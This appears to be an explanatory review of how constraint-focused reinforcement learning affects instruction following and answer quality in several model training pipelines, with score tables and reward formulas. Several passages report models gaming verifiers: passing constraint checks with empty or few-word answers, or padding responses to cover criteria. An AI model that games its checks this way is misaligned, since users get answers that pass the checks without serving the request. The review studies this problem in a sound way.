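The chip company NVIDIA published one of the most detailed records in *Nemotron-Cascade*. Its researchers put pretrained Qwen3 models through SFT and then five stages of reinforcement learning: human preferences (RLHF), constraints, maths, competitive programming and software engineering. The table covers two of the models, an 8B model that can answer with or without thinking and a 14B model that always thinks. On ArenaHard, a judge model compares the tested model's answers to difficult open-ended requests with another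 model's answers.

| After | 8B: IFEval | IFBench | ArenaHard | 14B: IFEval | IFBench | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.8 | 21.2 | 70.0 | 69.8 | 24.3 | 76.9 |
| Human preferences | 50.1 | 24.5 | 90.1 | 56.2 | 25.6 | 93.1 |
| Constraints | 90.4 | 40.5 | 88.0 | 81.3 | 40.4 | 90.2 |
| Maths | 92.1 | 40.4 | 87.0 | 84.3 | 41.0 | 89.3 |
| Programming | 90.7 | 38.1 | 87.8 | 81.8 | 41.0 | 89.8 |
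| Software engineering | 90.2 | 40.8 | 87.9 | 81.9 | 41.7 | 89.5 |

The sharpest conflict came in the preference stage, which raised two models' ArenaHard scores by 20.1 and 16.2 points but lowered their IFEval scores by 20.7 and 13.6. A third model, an 8B version that always runs in thinking mode, lost 20.8 points on IFEval. Each IFEval score averages eight responses to every prompt, so sampling noise can't explain drops of this size.

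NVIDIA's researchers offer two explanations but tested neither. One is that the reward model gives higher scores to qualities that people like but that can conflict with strict constraints. The other is that the preference prompts resemble IFEval's, so changes in the model's behaviour carry over to the test. IFBench scores rose slightly in the same stage, which doesn't fit a general loss of instruction following, but they were so low that they had little room to fall. Preference training had made InstructGPT better at following constraints, but InstructGPT started from a model that had never learned to follow instructions.

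The constraint stage then raised IFEval scores by 40.3 and 25.1 points. About half of that only recovered points lost earlier, since the gains over the SFT models were 19.6 and 11.5 points. The training prompts used IFEval's constraint types but none of IFBench's, so the IFBench gains of about 15 points are better evidence of a general skill.

ArenaHard scores fell by 2.1 and 2.9 points in the constraint stage and never returned to their peak. These losses are much smaller than Tülu 3 8B's on AlpacaEval 2, where constraint-only training cut its score by more than a third. The constraint stage also led the 8B model to use about 20% fewer reasoning tokens on programming problems, with a loss of only half a point of accuracy. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 77.8 to 74.5 and finished at 75.7, although the researchers describe most such losses as fully recoverable.

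The three later stages hardly changed instruction following. Between the constraint stage and the end of training, IFEval moved by less than one point in both models, and IFBench rose by 0.3 and 1.3 points. The researchers attribute this to reinforcement learning itself, in which a model is trained on its own responses and so keeps using old behaviour that still earns reward. They also kept the prompts for different skills apart. In an early experiment, leaving maths prompts in the preference stage lowered AIME 2025 performance by 2%, but they don't report how mixing prompts affects instruction following.

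The 8B model scored eight points higher than the 14B model on IFEval. The cause is hard to identify because the smaller model answered without thinking, received almost four times as many updates in the constraint stage, and was trained on a different reward.

### Two ways to guard response quality

In early experiments, rewarding models only for passing constraint checks had lowered their ArenaHard scores, so NVIDIA's researchers added a safeguard to the constraint stage. They used a different safeguard for each type of model.

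For the 8B model with two modes, the developers ran the preference stage in both modes but the constraint stage only in non-thinking mode. They suspected that a model already trained on preferences was less likely to write poor answers in non-thinking mode. The improvement in following constraints carried over to thinking mode, where the model scored 85.3 on IFEval. The ArenaHard scores also come from thinking mode, so the loss of 2.1 points may understate the constraint stage's effect on answers written in non-thinking mode.

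The models that always think had no second mode to protect, so the researchers changed their reward:

reward = 1 + σ(normalised preference score) if the response passes the verifier, and 0 otherwise

The preference score comes from the reward model used in the previous stage. The researchers normalise it within each group, as GRPO does with rewards, then apply the logistic function σ to turn it into a bonus between 0 and 1.

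Suppose the reward model gives 9 to each of the three real explanations of photosynthesis and 2 to the empty answer:

| Response | Passes every check | Normalised preference | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-mention answer | No | +0.58 | 0 | −0.97 |
| Essay | No | +0.58 | 0 | −0.97 |
| Empty answer | Yes | −1.73 | 1.15 | +0.63 |
| Full answer | Yes | +0.58 | 1.64 | +1.31 |

The full answer gets about twice the reinforcement of the empty one, but training still makes the empty answer more likely. Once the model can usually pass, training makes the empty answer less likely. In a group of three full answers and one empty answer, the empty answer's advantage is −1.73. But if a constraint is so hard that only the empty answer passes, its advantage is +1.73, and the reward model does not stop training from reinforcing it.

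ArenaHard scores still fell by 2.9 and 3.6 points for the two models trained this way. The researchers give no scores for the same models trained on the verifier alone, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Why Nemotron-Cascade 2 reversed the order

Three months later, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, moved constraint training to the start of reinforcement learning and preference training to a later stage. They say that strict instruction following and human preference can conflict. They report that constraint training can lower preference scores, whereas their new preference training hardly affects constraint scores, so they chose an order that let preference training recover the lost preference scores. This also let them drop the reward model from the constraint stage and reward responses only for passing the checks.

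This is a surprising choice, because the team behind the first Nemotron-Cascade had tried putting constraints before preferences and got much worse results. Neither team gives figures for the comparison. The preference stages themselves were very different:

| Preference stage | Nemotron-Cascade | Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | About 800 | About 30 |
| Weight on the KL penalty | 0 | 0.03 |
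| Reward model | 72 billion parameters, scores one response at a time | 235 billion parameters, reasons and compares pairs |
| Responses | With and without thinking for the two-mode model | With thinking only |

A short stage with a KL penalty should preserve more of the earlier training, so the differences in the first two rows may explain much of the change. The mode also mattered. When Yang and colleagues included responses without thinking, instruction following fell so far that they could not fully recover it. The pretrained model and the SFT data were also new, so comparing the two projects doesn't show which order is better.

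Between the constraint and preference stages, Yang and colleagues added a stage that combines skills from several checkpoints. The model writes a response, and a teacher model for that kind of prompt scores every token:

advantage of a token = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.1, the advantage is +1.39. If the teacher gives it 0.02 and the student 0.2, the advantage is −2.30. One teacher had been trained on preferences and another on constraints and related tasks, while the maths teacher was the SFT checkpoint. The student could therefore learn each skill from a model that still had it.

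This stage improved open-ended answers quickly. In 52 updates, scores on a newer version of ArenaHard rose from 71.5 to 85.5 for hard prompts and from 40.6 to 71.0 for creative writing. Yang and colleagues don't publish these scores from before constraint training, so that training may or may not have caused the low starting score for creative writing.

The model scored 83.1% on IFBench after constraint training and 82.9% when training finished. It also beat Nemotron-3-Nano, which NVIDIA had fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, by 11.4 points on IFBench and 15.8 on the newer ArenaHard, so one model can evidently do well on both kinds of test.

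It did less well on Multi-Challenge, which tests whether a model keeps track of earlier instructions and context in a conversation. It scored 45.3, against 60.0 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, although it led that model by 12.7 points on IFBench. Ranking the two models by their IFBench constraint scores would therefore mislead a user who cares about long conversations.

### Rufus-Air and preference training at the end

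*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token. After SFT, the team trained the model in stages, first on reasoning, then on coding, instruction following, three stages for agents (models that use tools over many steps), and finally on preferences, through RLHF. The team placed the rewards that are easiest to exploit near the end so that the model had less time to exploit them.

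For the instruction-following stage, the developers wrote 14,000 single prompts with two to six verifiable constraints each and 13,000 conversations with an average of 2.7 criteria each. One model played a user who tried to make the assistant fail by adding, revising or contradicting instructions. Programs checked the criteria that code could verify, and a judge model checked the rest. A response received a positive reward only if it met every criterion.

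| Test | Before the stage | After the stage |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| AdvancedIF | 45.5 | 62.9 |
| Multi-Challenge | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| GPQA, science questions | 67.9 | 71.1 |
| AIME 2025, competition maths | 87.6 | 86.4 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the stage did not reduce the model's reasoning ability. The last two rows are consistent with that, but the scores are noisy. The same checkpoint scored 71.1 on GPQA in this table and 73.4 in another, and repeated AIME 2025 tests of an earlier checkpoint differed by 4.6 points. A small loss could go unnoticed, and the GPQA gain may not be real.

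Rufus-Air's gains on AdvancedIF and Multi-Challenge are too large to dismiss in the same way. Most of the constraint-only runs lowered AdvancedIF scores, and none raised them nearly as much. Rufus-Air's training conversations resemble these two tests, which probably explains some of the difference.

The choice of criteria strongly affected response length. In one version, Chang and colleagues gave each prompt about ten criteria, including content that was desirable but not required. The model learned to write long, repetitive responses that covered as many criteria as possible. When the criteria included only required conditions, its final answers became shorter during training. The team didn't test open-ended quality immediately before and after this stage, so it's unclear whether the shorter answers lost only padding or also some of what the user wanted.

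The first such scores in the pipeline come three stages later, just before RLHF:

| Model | ArenaHard v2, hard prompts | ArenaHard v2, creative writing | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rufus-Air before RLHF | 83.1 | 38.6 | – |
| Rufus-Air, finished | 89.1 | 53.0 | 76.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 55.0 | 60.3 | 33.6 |

Rufus-Air and GLM-4.5-Air are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, and GLM-4.5-Air comes from the base model's original developer. Rufus-Air is far better than GLM-4.5-Air at hard prompts and constraints but worse at creative writing. Constraint training could have contributed to the weak writing, as could any other training stage before RLHF.

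RLHF did not reduce instruction following. In the team's checks during that stage, IFBench went from 80.0 to 80.7. Two earlier choices of prompts had lowered instruction following, and the team kept prompts with complex constraints out of the stage because the reward model couldn't judge them reliably. The released checkpoint came from iteration 29, so this preference stage was about as short as the one in Nemotron-Cascade 2. Constraint scores held steady in both projects, whereas the 800-update stage in the first Nemotron-Cascade came before its large drop on IFEval. The difference in length is a plausible cause, but that model had not yet been through constraint training, so its instruction following may also have been easier to disrupt.

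### The OLMo 3 checkpoints

ArenaHard requests don't come with added constraints, so the evaluations in these recipes don't measure how well a model answers the constrained prompts it was trained to follow. Yoon and colleagues measured this for OLMo 3, a family of openly released models whose developers published checkpoints from both the DPO and RLVR stages.

In all three matched pairs, the RLVR checkpoint satisfied more constraints on IFBench than the DPO checkpoint but gave lower-quality answers. Its answers were also less probable given the request alone. Yoon and colleagues saw the same combination in their own training runs that rewarded only meeting the constraints, where some answers shrank to a few words.

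The RLVR stage for OLMo 3 trained the model on other tasks as well as constraints. Rewards for those tasks evidently didn't prevent the decline and may have caused part of it, for example by encouraging terse answers. The constraints themselves could also have forced some of the decline. Yoon and colleagues don't report quality separately for the prompts that both OLMo 3 checkpoints passed.

The three pairs also share a training recipe, so they are closer to one observation than to three. To isolate the effect of the constraint reward, a researcher would have to repeat the RLVR stage from the same DPO checkpoint without the constraint prompts.

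### When breaking a rule costs the whole task

Failing to follow instructions can stop an agent from learning a task at all. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models built for long coding tasks. Their system messages can contain rules about which tools to use, answer format or persona. Without specific training on such rules, the models tended to stop following them during reinforcement learning. They then earned no reward on over half of agentic tasks because they had broken a rule before their code was checked.

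Suppose eight attempts at a bug fix all use a forbidden tool, and three of them repair the bug. All eight get zero, so training doesn't favor the three correct repairs over the five failed ones. This is the reverse of what can happen in constraint-only training, where an empty answer can get full marks.

Poolside fixed this in SFT. A model wrote extra rules to suit each coding task, and the developers added them to the system message. A teacher model then produced examples that solved the task and obeyed the rules. To track progress, the team added similar rules to a version of SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software bugs. This version is scored by a pass rate for completed tasks and a follow rate for rules obeyed, with a judge model assessing each rule separately.

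Poolside says that its trials with different versions of this data improved scores on the modified test and also raised the pass rate directly. It gives no figures for either, and better examples could have improved coding regardless of the rules. The result is still plausible for tasks like these, because software tests check whether the code works, so a model can't raise its pass rate by following the rules without doing the task.

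### Where the reports and the controlled runs disagree

NVIDIA's early experiments and the OLMo 3 checkpoints support the main result of the controlled runs, that rewarding a model for passing constraint checks can lower the quality of its answers. The reports agree less with those runs about how training on maths and coding affects instruction following.

Models that other developers had fine-tuned on maths solutions lost an average of 19 points on IFEval. In Nemotron-Cascade, however, the maths stage raised IFEval scores by 1.4 to 3.0 points. Rufus-Air's IFEval score rose from 88.3 to 90.5 over its reasoning and coding stages, and its IFBench score rose from 57.8 to 63.8. The most likely explanation is the type of training. The models with large losses were trained to imitate long solutions in a single subject, while Nemotron-Cascade and Rufus-Air began with broad SFT and then used reinforcement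 learning. CARE-RL, which also used reinforcement learning, found a loss of only about one point from maths training.

Laguna's models got worse at following system-message rules during reinforcement learning, so this kind of training can't be assumed safe for instruction following in general. The type of rule may be part of the reason, because a ban on a tool has to hold through a long series of actions, while most IFEval constraints apply to a single answer.

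None of the recipes' developers report how often a response both meets its constraints and answers the request well, and none repeat the whole pipeline to show how much the results vary by chance. Yoon and colleagues note that several technical reports on frontier models assess instruction following only by IFBench's constraint score. When they tested models whose developers had used reinforcement learning for instruction following, including DeepSeek V4, the models tended to score high on constraints but low on response quality. Developers already generate IFBench responses to compute the constraint score, so they could have a judge model rate the same responses after every stage with little extra computation.
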